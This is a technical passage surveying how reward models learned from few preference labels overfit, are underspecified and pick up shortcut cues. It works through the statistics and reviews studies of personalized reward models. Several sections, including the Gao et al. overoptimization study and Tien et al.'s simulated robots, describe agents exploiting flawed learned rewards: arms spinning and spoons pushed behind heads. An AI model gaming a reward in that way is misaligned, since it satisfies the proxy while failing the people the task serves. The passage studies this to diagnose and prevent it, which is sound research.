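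$$C(n, d) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{k}.$$

When $n$ is at most $d$, the sum covers every term and $C(n,d) = 2^n$, so every labelling is separable. This also follows from the 300 equations $\theta \cdot x_i = y_i$ in 1,024 unknowns, which have a solution for any labels if the $x_i$ are linearly independent. A scoring head could therefore fit the labels with 100% accuracy even if an evaluator had tossed a coin for each pair.

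Labels can still be separable when they outnumber features. At $n = 2d$, or 2,048 pairs in the example, half of all labellings are separable. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) covers logistic regression, which has the same form as a Bradley-Terry fit. It shows that as the numbers of features and labels grow, random labels are almost always separable if the ratio of features to labels exceeds one half, and almost never if it is smaller. The ratio in the example is 3.4.

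When the labels are separable, the Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum. Each doubling of $\theta$ doubles every gap between winner and loser, which makes the recorded choices more probable. Unless the researchers stop early or penalize large weights, training pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, even for pairs on which the evaluator may have guessed.

Pairing every good image with every bad one does not prevent overfitting, even though 64 marks can produce hundreds of pairs. If the 64 embeddings are linearly independent, some $\theta$ gives every good image a score of 1 and every bad one a score of 0, which ranks all the pairs correctly.

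Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that the assumption of general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, as images are often thought to do. They define a *separation capacity*, the number of points beyond which most labellings become impossible to separate. This capacity is $2d$ for points in general position, but they show that for data made up of several low-dimensional pieces it is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. If the 300 differences in the example all lay in one 30-dimensional subspace, the capacity would be 60, and coin-toss labels on 300 pairs would essentially never be separable. Perfect training accuracy would then be good evidence that the scorer had found a real pattern.

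Real embeddings seldom lie exactly in such a subspace, however. Cover's count does not depend on how much the embeddings vary in each direction, so a tiny amount of variation in the remaining 994 directions is enough to separate the examples, provided the weights can be large. Whether a fit uses those directions depends on the fitting method as well as the data.

### How far the learned direction strays

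To see how much of a learned reward consists of chance cues, suppose that the evaluator's choices do reflect the features to some extent. Let

$$x_i = y_i\,\mu + z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is standard normal noise in $d$ dimensions and $\mu$ is a fixed vector that points in the true direction of preference. Its length $s$ is the strength of the signal. The simplest way to estimate the direction is to average label times feature:

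$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i z_i.$$

The last term is an average of $n$ independent noise vectors. Each of its $d$ coordinates has variance $1/n$, so its squared length is close to $d/n$. In a high-dimensional space it is also nearly at right angles to $\mu$. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) proves both facts for a version of this estimator with several classes. By Pythagoras, the squared length of $\hat\theta$ is then about $s^2 + d/n$, and the cosine of its angle with the true direction is

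$$\cos(\hat\theta, \mu) \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + d/n}}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the learned direction matches the true one exactly, and a cosine of 0 means the two are unrelated. The accuracy on new pairs is $\Phi(s \cos(\hat\theta, \mu))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $s = 0.5$, even the true direction $\mu$ would give only 69% accuracy, because the evaluator's choices are noisy.

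| Labels | Features that vary | Cosine with the true direction | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,024 | 0.26 | 55% |
| 30,000 | 1,024 | 0.94 | 68% |
| 300 | 30 | 0.85 | 66% |

With 300 labels and 1,024 features, the squared cosine between the learned and true directions is 0.07, so about 93% of the learned direction's squared length is noise. A generator that moves its outputs one unit along the learned direction moves them only 0.26 units along the true one, and the rest of the movement follows chance cues.

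Agreement with the training labels does not reveal this. Each label helped determine $\hat\theta$, which adds about $d/n$ to the margin by which $\hat\theta$ predicts that label correctly. In the example, the estimator agrees with about 97% of its training labels, and it would do so even if the evaluator had chosen each label by coin toss ($s = 0$).

In this model the average is the maximum likelihood estimate of $\mu$, so a more sophisticated method can improve on it only with outside information, such as knowing that only a few features matter. Identifying those features from the same labels is hard if each one carries little of the signal. Suppose 25 features each have a true correlation of about 0.1 with the labels, which together gives $s = 0.5$. Roughly 80 of the other 999 will show a correlation at least that strong by chance.

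### Why pretrained embeddings can beat the worst case

A few hundred labels can be enough because the number needed depends on how many directions the outputs vary in appreciably (third row of the table). In embeddings from pretrained networks, this is often much smaller than the number of coordinates. For example, pictures of mountains from a train window differ mainly in things like scenery, light, season and framing.

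The remaining directions can have small, nonzero variance. With unequal variances, the noise term $d/n$ becomes the sum of all the variances divided by $n$. Suppose 30 directions have variance 1 and the other 994 have variance 0.01. The sum is about 40 instead of 1,024, and with 300 labels the cosine is 0.81. The 300 pairs are still in general position and any labelling is still separable, so the separability count doesn't reflect the improvement. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) gives an upper bound on the averaging estimator's error for any covariance between features, so this argument doesn't require independent features.

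This depends on the evaluator caring about something the embedding represents strongly. If the preference instead lies along one of the weak directions, and is just as clear relative to the variation there, $s$ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, the noise stays the same, and the cosine falls to 0.14. An evaluator who wants a hand with five fingers may be in this position if the embedding mostly encodes skin tone, pose and background. Rescaling every direction to equal variance would amplify the weak ones but also bring back the noise of the original example.

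Strong directions are not necessarily relevant either. Brightness and season are probably among the 30 dominant directions, so chance cues in a pretrained embedding are likely to be broad visible properties of a picture, which a generator can easily change.

### What 60 held-out labels can show

Held-out labels do expose overfitting, since a chance cue is useless on pairs that played no part in the fit. But they can only measure it roughly. If researchers set aside 60 of the 300 labels and the scorer gets 80% of them right, the standard error is

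$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{60}} \approx 0.052,$$

and a 95% interval extends about ten points either way. The true accuracy could be 70% or 90%. Narrowing the interval to two points either way would take about 1,500 held-out labels, five times as many as the whole collection.

Cross-validation makes better use of the data. The researchers split the labels into five parts and fit five scorers, each on a different four of the parts, then test each scorer on the remaining part. Testing on all 300 labels shrinks the naive interval to about 4.5 points either way. This interval is slightly too narrow because the five scorers share most of their training data, and it describes the fitting procedure more than any one scorer.

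The held-out set also becomes less reliable as a team reuses it to choose settings. Suppose a team tries 20 settings for the embedding, the penalty and the training length, and keeps whichever does best on the 60 held-out labels. If every setting had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, the winner would score about 81%. In practice the errors overlap, so the inflation is smaller, but the team has overfitted to the held-out set just as the scorer overfits to the training set.

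Overall accuracy also does not identify which cue a reward has learned. If greenery decides only one close choice in 20, a reward that favours green and a reward that favours snow would differ on about three of the 60 labels, which is well within the margin of error.

### Many rewards fit equally well

In the running example, the scoring heads that satisfy all 300 equations exactly form a family with 724 free dimensions. These heads all give the same scores to every labelled pair but can rank new pairs in opposite orders. The starting weights, the order of the data and the penalty on large weights determine which of them training returns. If no labelled image contained snow, for instance, the head's response to snow depends entirely on these training details and on what the embedding associates with snow.

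D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained the same image classifier repeatedly on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million human-labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs, but their accuracies differed much more on pixelated or otherwise degraded ones.

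Underspecification can persist even with a million labels. It is a different problem from overfitting, since those classifiers all generalized well to new photographs from the same source. With 300 labels, both problems occur. The scorer will be partly wrong even on new outputs similar to those it was trained on, and its errors will differ each time somebody trains it, so it can be useful to compare scorers trained on separate labels.

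### Images that share a seed

The calculations so far assume independent labels. Feedback on generated images often violates this assumption, because images that start from similar noise tend to share a layout, a palette and a season. HERO reuses starting noise, so its 512 marks contain less information than 512 marks on unrelated images would.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If labels come in groups of $m$, and two members of a group correlate at $\rho$, the effective number of labels is

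$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If 300 images come from ten seeds, 30 per seed, a correlation of 0.1 between images from the same seed reduces the effective sample size to 77, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 19.

In the extreme case, an image's seed determines both its label and its features. Suppose five of the ten seeds give good images and five give bad ones, and each of 1,024 two-valued features takes either value with equal probability for each seed. The probability that a given feature matches the labels perfectly or inverts them is then $2/2^{10}$, or 1 in 512. About two of the 1,024 features will therefore separate all 300 images into good and bad without error, though both may be unrelated to the target.

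A random split into training and held-out images will not catch a cue that belongs to a seed, because images from every seed end up on both sides and the cue predicts the held-out labels as well as the training ones. Researchers need to hold out whole seeds instead. With ten seeds, holding out a fifth leaves only two for testing, so the error bar of ten points on 60 labels is far too narrow.

### The threshold of 2,000 comparisons

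Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made an early measurement of how reward models behave with little data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict which of two answers to a prompt was better. They simulated the labels with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one, so the labels contained no random errors.

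With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly improved on chance, whatever their size. Beyond that point all of them got better with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues also checked whether the small datasets had simply allowed too few training steps. Going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the results after optimization, while four times as much data made a substantial one. (Their main subject was how the evaluator's score rises and then falls as a generator optimizes against such a reward model.)

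It is almost certainly a coincidence that the figure of 2,000 is close to 2,048, the capacity Cover's theorem gives for 1,024 features. Larger language models have wider embeddings, so by Cover's count the threshold would differ for each size. Gao and colleagues found roughly the same threshold for all sizes, though they caution that this contradicts some of their other internal results and may be an artefact of the setup.

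The reward models in this experiment started from general language models that had not been trained to score answers, so all their information about the evaluator had to come from the comparisons. Later methods work with far fewer labels per person, mainly because they start from a model already trained on many other people's labels.

### Personalized reward models

A personalized reward model predicts one user's choices. Three recent methods do this for chatbot answers and text summaries using 5 to 150 comparisons per user, and each handles the shortage of labels differently.

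*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) personalizes a language model judge through its prompt, without fitting any weights for the user. A language model guesses why the user preferred one answer to another, and the method discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction. It runs this process ten times on different subsets of the user's comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts a few held-out comparisons. The model then uses these explanations to write a short description of the user. This description and some of the user's past choices go into the judge's prompt.

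Ryan and colleagues tested the method on human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, and PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries. The median user supplied 7 comparisons in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, the full method raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, each additional comparison from a user, between 2 and 15, raised accuracy by about 0.8 points.

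A reward model trained on all users' comparisons, without personalization, did better than any of these judges, reaching 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding the descriptions raised these figures by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

The selection step can also favor a worthless set of explanations by chance. If the method held back three comparisons, such a set would predict all three correctly one time in eight, and at least one of ten independent worthless sets would do so 74% of the time. Some evidence suggests that the descriptions are rather generic. PRISM users had stated what they wanted from a chatbot, and another language model judged whether each description matched its user's statement. It found a match for 56% of the largest model's descriptions, compared with 46–47% when descriptions were paired with random users. Ryan and colleagues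 also note that one can't tell from a bare choice whether the content or the presentation of an answer decided it. Users can at least read a written description and object to it.

Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *One Adapts to Any*, reduces what there is to learn about each user to two numbers. The reward is a weighted sum of two base functions,

$$r_u(x) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x) + w_{u,2}\,\phi_2(x),$$

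which all users share and which work on the embedding of an existing reward model. For each training user, the method takes one gradient step from a common starting point on a few of that user's comparisons and tests the result on the others. It then adjusts both the starting point and the base functions so that this single step works better. For a new user, only the two weights change.

The gain over a non-personalized Bradley-Terry model on the same embedding was small. On PRISM, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 64.9%. On human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, it rose from 67.8% to 68.8% with 100 comparisons per training user, and from 68.1% to 69.3% with 150. New users supplied 50 comparisons in both cases. Replacing the embedding with one from a newer reward model added another 0.4 to 0.8 points, nearly as much as personalization had.

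For the tenth of PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, it was about 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Selection could explain part of this. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and only ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37% by chance. Cai and colleagues tested only how well the rewards predict choices and did not train a generator on them. They warn that rewards learned from scarce, narrow feedback are especially open to exploitation.

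*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar structure, with two or five shared functions on a frozen embedding of 4,096 numbers. It also trains on unlabelled answers. After a first fit, it labels the answers for which the user's learned reward gives a confident prediction, then trains again. The table gives its accuracy for users whose comparisons helped train the shared functions ("known") and for users who arrived later ("new"). The last column shows the better of two non-personalized scorers.

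| Comparisons | Source of labels | Pairs per user (known / new) | PerSPL accuracy (known / new) | Without personalization (known / new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 45 / 9 | 95.7% / 95.5% | 88.8% / 89.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated users, human ratings | 50 / 10 | 71.6% / 71.2% | 67.0% / 67.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 25 / 12 | 83.0% / 81.0% | 80.3% / 78.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Human | 100 / 50 | 70.7% / 70.1% | 64.5% / 64.6% |
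| Reddit summaries | Human | 150 / 50 | 70.9% / 70.3% | 64.5% / 65.2% |

The 95.5% accuracy from nine comparisons is weak evidence of how well PerSPL would work for real people, because each simulated user in PersonalLLM is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, which is close to the form that PerSPL assumes. With real users on Chatbot Arena, twelve comparisons raised accuracy by about three points.

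Comparisons between papers need some care. On the Reddit summaries, the non-personalized Bradley-Terry model scored about 68% in Cai and colleagues' experiments and 63–65% in Xu and colleagues', a gap larger than most of the improvements either group reports.

Fitting so few weights limits overfitting to the user's own labels. By Cover's formula, two free weights can separate only 3.5% of all labellings of nine comparisons, whereas 4,096 free weights could separate every one. Five weights and ten comparisons leave more room for overfitting, since half of all labellings are then separable, although PerSPL reduces that share by requiring the weights to be positive and sum to one. But with so few weights, more labels soon stop helping. In a harder version of the HelpSteer2 test, going from 10 to 50 comparisons for a new user raised accuracy only from 65.5% to 66.0%, which suggests that the shared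 functions limit accuracy.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is designed so that general quality doesn't reveal which answer a user would prefer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two good answers to each question, one that met the user's criteria and one that deliberately ignored them. It was also the best judge, scoring 75.9% in its best subject area without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute such results to an overlap between personal criteria and what people like in general. The model's task may also have been easier because it had written the answers itself, or because the rejected answers were somewhat less helpful, as rated by human annotators. Reward models fine-tuned for personalization scored between 49% and 68%, but the comparison puts them at a disadvantage because the benchmark has only one question per user and Ma and colleagues had to adapt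 the methods to fit.

One user's labels cannot correct the cues in the shared functions, because a PerSPL reward is always a mixture of those functions with positive weights. If both functions in a two-function model give higher scores to longer summaries, then every user's reward favours length, even for someone who chose the shorter summary all 50 times.

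## Shortcut learning: cues that survive a held-out test

New labels from the same source expose chance cues but not confounded ones. If a generator draws nearly all its window frames with green slopes behind them, greenery will predict the evaluator's next 300 choices about as well as the first 300. A *shortcut* is a learned reliance on a confounded cue. It works on held-out data from the same source and fails on data from elsewhere.

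In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) distinguish shortcuts from overfitting by the tests each passes. An overfitted rule works only on the training data, while a shortcut also works on held-out data, but only the intended rule still works when the data change systematically. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their locations instead of their appearance.

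The training pictures fitted both rules equally well, so which rule was learned depended on the network. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which processes every part of a picture in the same way, could not have taken this shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scans, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. More scans from the same hospitals would not have helped, because they would have contained the same token.

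### Fifteen informative pairs out of 300

A cue is rarely perfectly confounded with the target, so a set of labels usually contains a few *conflict pairs*, in which the cue favours one output and the target favours the other. If the two agree in 95% of 300 pairs, only the other 15 can show which one the evaluator was following.

A scorer that used the cue alone would get 95% of the labels right, missing about three in a held-out set of 60. If the evaluator also mislabels one pair in ten, a scorer that follows the target perfectly will agree with 90% of the labels and one that follows the cue with 86%. That is a difference of two or three labels out of 60.

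Fifteen conflict pairs can be enough to find the right answer, but training may take a while to get there. Let the Bradley-Terry score gap between winner and loser be $u + v$ when the cue agrees with the target and $u - v$ when it conflicts, where $u$ is the contribution of the target and $v$ that of the cue. With error-free labels, the average loss per pair is

$$L = -0.95 \log \sigma(u+v) - 0.05 \log \sigma(u-v).$$

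If $u$ and $v$ both start at zero and the two features have the same scale, the first gradient step raises $v$ 0.9 times as much as $u$. If the cue's coordinate in the embedding is instead three times as large, the gradient on its weight is three times as large, and each unit of weight moves the score three times as far, so $v$ at first grows $9 \times 0.9 = 8.1$ times as fast as $u$. After one step, the scorer is right on all 285 ordinary pairs and wrong on all 15 conflict pairs.

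As the scorer fits the 285 pairs better, their gradients shrink and the 15 conflict pairs have more influence on the weights. Eventually $u$ overtakes $v$ and the scorer ranks everything correctly. But early stopping and penalties on large weights, both standard precautions against overfitting, can leave the scorer in its first phase.

The cue keeps some influence even after very long training. As $u$ grows without limit, $v$ settles at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 1.5$. Two images that meet the target equally well but differ in the cue would then differ in score by 1.5, giving a predicted 81% chance that the evaluator chooses the one with the cue, when the right prediction is 50%. The 300 labels don't correct this because none of them is for a pair of images that meet the target equally well.

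Pairs that the evaluator marks as ties would push $v$ towards zero directly. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses this idea and selects ties by how much each one affects the model's reliance on spurious features.

### Why the easier feature wins

In this calculation the target was the better predictor, but the cue had more influence at first because its coordinate was larger. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these two properties *predictivity* and *availability*. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from its input.

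They varied predictiveness and availability separately in artificial data with 3,200 training examples. Each example had a core feature, whose sign gave the correct label 90% of the time, and a shortcut feature that was at most as reliable. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its contribution to the input or passed the core feature through extra nonlinear layers. They then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier, which also uses the shortcut a little when that helps. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks.

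Linear networks showed little of this bias. Hermann and colleagues also derived a theoretical result for wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If $a_i$ is the availability of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ is its average distance from the decision boundary, in standard deviations, such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu = 1.04$. Taken at face value, the result implies that the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature is 24% more available. But the proof depends on several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative, so the result indicates the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to its size.

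A linear scoring head on a fixed embedding is not necessarily safe. The embedding comes from a nonlinear network whose training has already determined which features of a picture get large coordinates. The linear head in the calculation above also needed long, unpenalized training to recover.

*Simplicity bias*, a closely related idea, is the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest function that fits the data. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that Shah and colleagues used it to explain shortcuts in 2020. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models relied on a feature with a linear relationship to the label rather than a more predictive one with a nonlinear relationship. Simplicity and size can both make a feature more available. When Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, a standard image classifier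 relied on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was less predictive.

The same happened with photographs in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds. The researchers kept the bird's predictivity at 99%. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of the accuracy. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that predictivity and availability are hard to separate in practice, because its measure of a shortcut's availability rose with the correlation between the shortcut and the true label.

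In a picture of mountains seen from a train, season and light affect almost every pixel, while two trains about to collide may occupy a small corner. The number of fingers on a hand is also a small detail, and extracting it takes some computation. When an evaluator cares about details like these, the feature to be learned has low availability.

### Three simulated robots

Tien and colleagues carried out the most detailed early study of shortcuts in learned rewards. Their three main tasks, all simulated, were the robot feeding task described earlier; Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a point; and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task had a formula for the true reward, which served as the target and supplied the labels.

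The researchers trained an expert on the true reward, then recorded runs in which it acted at random between 0% and 100% of the time. They compared every pair among 40, 120 or 324 of these runs, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 labelled pairs. A small neural network learned a reward from the pairs, and a new agent trained on that reward for a million steps. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs.

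The table shows the learned reward's accuracy on the test pairs, then the success rate of agents trained on the learned reward, and last the success rate of agents trained on the true reward. Success rates are averages over three seeds.

| Task | 780 pairs | 7,140 pairs | 52,326 pairs | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 93.9% / 0.04 | 96.2% / 0.05 | 96.6% / 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 89.1% / 0.06 | 96.0% / 0.44 | 97.6% / 0.60 | 0.99 |
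| Itch Scratching | 86.9% / 0.00 | 91.8% / 0.00 | 92.8% / 0.01 | 0.97 |

With the largest set, the learned rewards ranked 93% to 98% of new pairs correctly, yet agents trained on them nearly always failed at two of the three tasks. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing agent a higher score than the successful one (45.0 versus 3.4 in Reacher), so poor training of the agents can't explain the failures.

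The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun very fast. The learned reward correctly gave a lower score to an arm that only folded than to one that reached the target, so the researchers looked for the cause of the behavior with *saliency maps*. These show the gradient of the reward with respect to each input at each moment, which is how much the reward would change if that input changed slightly. The gradient for the arm's angular velocity was positive but small, reflecting a slight correlation between fast movement and high reward in the training runs. A second map showed how much each input varied during a run, and the spinning arm's velocities covered a huge range. The small gradient multiplied by this range gave a large reward, which neither map alone would have revealed.

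In the Feeding task, the reward's gradient with respect to the signed distance from spoon to mouth stayed positive, although a correct reward's gradient would change sign as the spoon passed the mouth. The agent moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head, where the training data had few examples. The scratching agent kept its tool near the itch but turned the last section of its arm in circles, because the reward put too much weight on the movements of two joints.

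### Extra features, wrong labels and missing causes

Some inputs to the reward model, such as joint angles and velocities in Reacher, had no effect on the true reward. Removing these distractors greatly improved the Reacher agent, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse it did. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the main error involved the spoon's position. The true reward does depend on that position, so the problem was the feature's form, which deleting suspicious features can't fix.

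Tien and colleagues also simulated imperfect evaluators. One chose according to Bradley-Terry probabilities and so occasionally preferred the worse run, one discounted early events, one skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and one mislabelled 10% of pairs at random. Test accuracy stayed high while the agents' performance dropped sharply. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

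The Bradley-Terry evaluator got fewer than 3% of labels wrong, but that can still be many errors compared with the number of conflict pairs. Such an evaluator errs mostly on close calls. If the conflict pairs are close calls, the errors will concentrate where there is the least evidence against the cue. The paper doesn't report which labels were wrong, so this is only a possible explanation.

In another test, the researchers hid the food from the Feeding reward model, although the labels still depended on whether it reached the patient's mouth. The agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model could observe the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information affected reward learning rather than the agent's ability to do the task. The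 table reports only 60% success for the same task, far below the 97% here, which suggests that the results depend considerably on the set-up.

### A distance that depends on where it is measured

*EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) is a way to compare two reward functions without training an agent. It first removes differences that can't affect which behaviour is best. It then calculates

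$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen set of states. The distance is 0 for a perfect match, 0.707 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the true reward and the rewards learned by a smaller and a larger model. On the training states, the larger model was closer to the true reward (0.210 against 0.233). On the states that agents visited while optimizing the learned rewards, it was further away (0.707 against 0.598), and its correlation with the true reward fell from about 0.91 to zero. Imperfect labels had a similar but weaker effect in Feeding. A reward learned from the Bradley-Terry evaluator's labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from error-free labels on training states (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on states visited during optimization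 (0.164 against 0.130).

When two features move together in the training states, one can replace the other with almost no effect on the correlation, but they stop moving together under optimization. The reward with the food hidden was an exception. Its distance was already 0.684 on training states, presumably because no visible feature was a good enough substitute for the missing one.

### Too few labels, or too easy a cue?

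These failures could mean that the reward models had too few labels, or that they would have relied on the easy features however many labels they had. The 780-pair runs offer some support for the first explanation. In Feeding, training accuracy with 780 pairs was 97.6% but test accuracy was only 89.1%, so the reward model was overfitting as well as relying on a shortcut. With more pairs, the gap nearly closed and the success rate rose from 6% to 60%.

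The HalfCheetah task also supports this explanation, and more clearly. A simulated animal has to run, and the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input. With 780 pairs, the learned reward reached 97% validation accuracy but still scored the poor agent trained on it above the expert. With 7,140 pairs it scored the two about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the expert higher. The agent trained on this last reward still did badly, which the researchers attribute to the reinforcement learning. A few thousand labels seem to be enough when the target is this easy to extract.

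Itch Scratching, by contrast, reports that neither 67 times as many pairs nor a larger network produced an agent that could scratch, although the inputs contained everything needed to recognize scratching. Adding a single input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched successfully greatly improved performance. This input contained no new information but made the target more available.

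Neither explanation considers where the data came from. Adding runs of the same kind produces more conflict pairs but leaves their share of the data about the same, and if the expert almost never moves the spoon behind the head, even 52,326 pairs contain little evidence about that region. The number of pairs also overstates the evidence, since the 52,326 pairs come from only 324 runs and the 780 pairs from only 40. These two problems compound each other in a small feedback set, because the model needs more conflict pairs to unlearn an easy cue and has few of them.

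In an experiment that Tien and colleagues describe as preliminary, the agent still did poorly after 50 rounds of labelling its own behaviour, which should supply the missing conflict pairs, where the spurious cue and the true reward favour different runs. In each round, they sampled ten runs from the latest agent, labelled them against each other and the old data, and continued training both the reward model and the agent.

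Chen and colleagues had more success by choosing which runs to compare. Their method picks the run whose place in the ranking would be most informative for the reward model, then finds that place through a series of comparisons. In a version of the water-glass task with lava to avoid, it earned an average true return of 17.7 (standard deviation 2.0) over five seeds, compared with 8.7 (standard deviation 12.8) for ordinary preference learning with the same number of simulated comparisons. The ordinary method found the right goal with some seeds and rewarded the wrong one with others, as one would expect from underspecification.

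### Shortcuts from 25 labels

The smallest robot experiment used 780 pairs. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) tested much smaller sets, although its classifiers learned object categories rather than preferences. Each task had five categories, with one or five labelled images per category. In the biased tasks, each category had its own attribute, so all the vases might be blue and all the bowls green. The test images broke this pattern, for example by showing a green vase. A captioning model identified the attributes, and the labels came from existing datasets.

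ProtoNet, one of the ten methods tested, assigns an image to the category with the nearest average embedding. This resembles HERO's reward for similarity to the best image. The table shows ProtoNet's accuracy on the worst category in each task, averaged over 3,000 tasks.

| Dataset | Labels per task | Random tasks | Biased tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 5 | 22.0% | 14.0% |
| miniImageNet | 25 | 52.0% | 32.1% |
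| tieredImageNet | 5 | 27.1% | 14.5% |
| tieredImageNet | 25 | 62.5% | 31.0% |

The accuracy gap between random and biased tasks widened with more labels, from 8 to 20 points on miniImageNet and from 13 to 32 on tieredImageNet. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that five examples demonstrate a spurious correlation more strongly than one does. This is plausible, because five blue vases in different rooms make blueness stand out more than one blue vase does. But random-task accuracy was also higher with more labels, and as a share of that accuracy the loss grew only from 36% to 38% on miniImageNet and from 47% to 50% on tieredImageNet. The biased tasks also used test images with few other helpful attributes, which may have made them harder for reasons unrelated to the cue. It is safer to conclude that extra labels from a biased source raised accuracy without reducing the relative loss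 from the bias.

### How strong does the correlation have to be?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, varied the strength of a planted correlation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 questions, half factual and half mathematical, and let it use web search and a Python interpreter. In the main experiment, every factual question ended with an instruction to put the answer between special tags. They then added the same instruction to maths questions and counted unnecessary searches.

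When the instruction appeared only with factual questions, it raised the search rate on one set of maths problems by 21.7 percentage points. The increase was 12.1 points at 90% alignment between cue and tool, and 11.7 at 80%. It was zero at 70%, and no more than about two points at 60% and 50%. A second set of problems showed the same sudden drop.

This apparent threshold comes from one training run at each level. The researchers also trained policies directly on whether final answers were correct, rather than training reward models on preferences, so 70% can't be assumed to be a safe level for a learned reward. Planting cues for the Python tool in the maths questions produced almost no shortcut. The model barely improved at maths during training, and the researchers suggest that a cue becomes attached to a tool only once the model has learned to use that tool well.

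### Training a reward to ignore a cue

If researchers can name and measure a cue, they can penalize its influence during training. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this for several cues at once with a method called PRISM, which has no connection with the conversation dataset of the same name. It measures length and variety of vocabulary by simple counts, and asks GPT-4o to rate qualities such as sycophancy. Its loss is

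$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r(w_i) - r(l_i) - \lambda_1 K_i\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \operatorname{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2,$$

where $\Phi_j$ is the $j$-th measured cue. The similarity $K_i$ is near 1 if the two answers in a pair have similar cues and near 0 if they differ. Subtracting it makes the model work harder on pairs in which the cues can't explain the choice. The effect is mild, because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1 and so can't increase a pair's gradient by more than about 10%. The last term penalizes correlation between the reward and each cue within a training batch.

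Ye and colleagues trained PRISM on eight public preference datasets, so their results provide little evidence about sets of a few hundred examples. PRISM scored 87.8% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model built on the same language model. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, its correlations with length, tone and sycophancy were close to zero.

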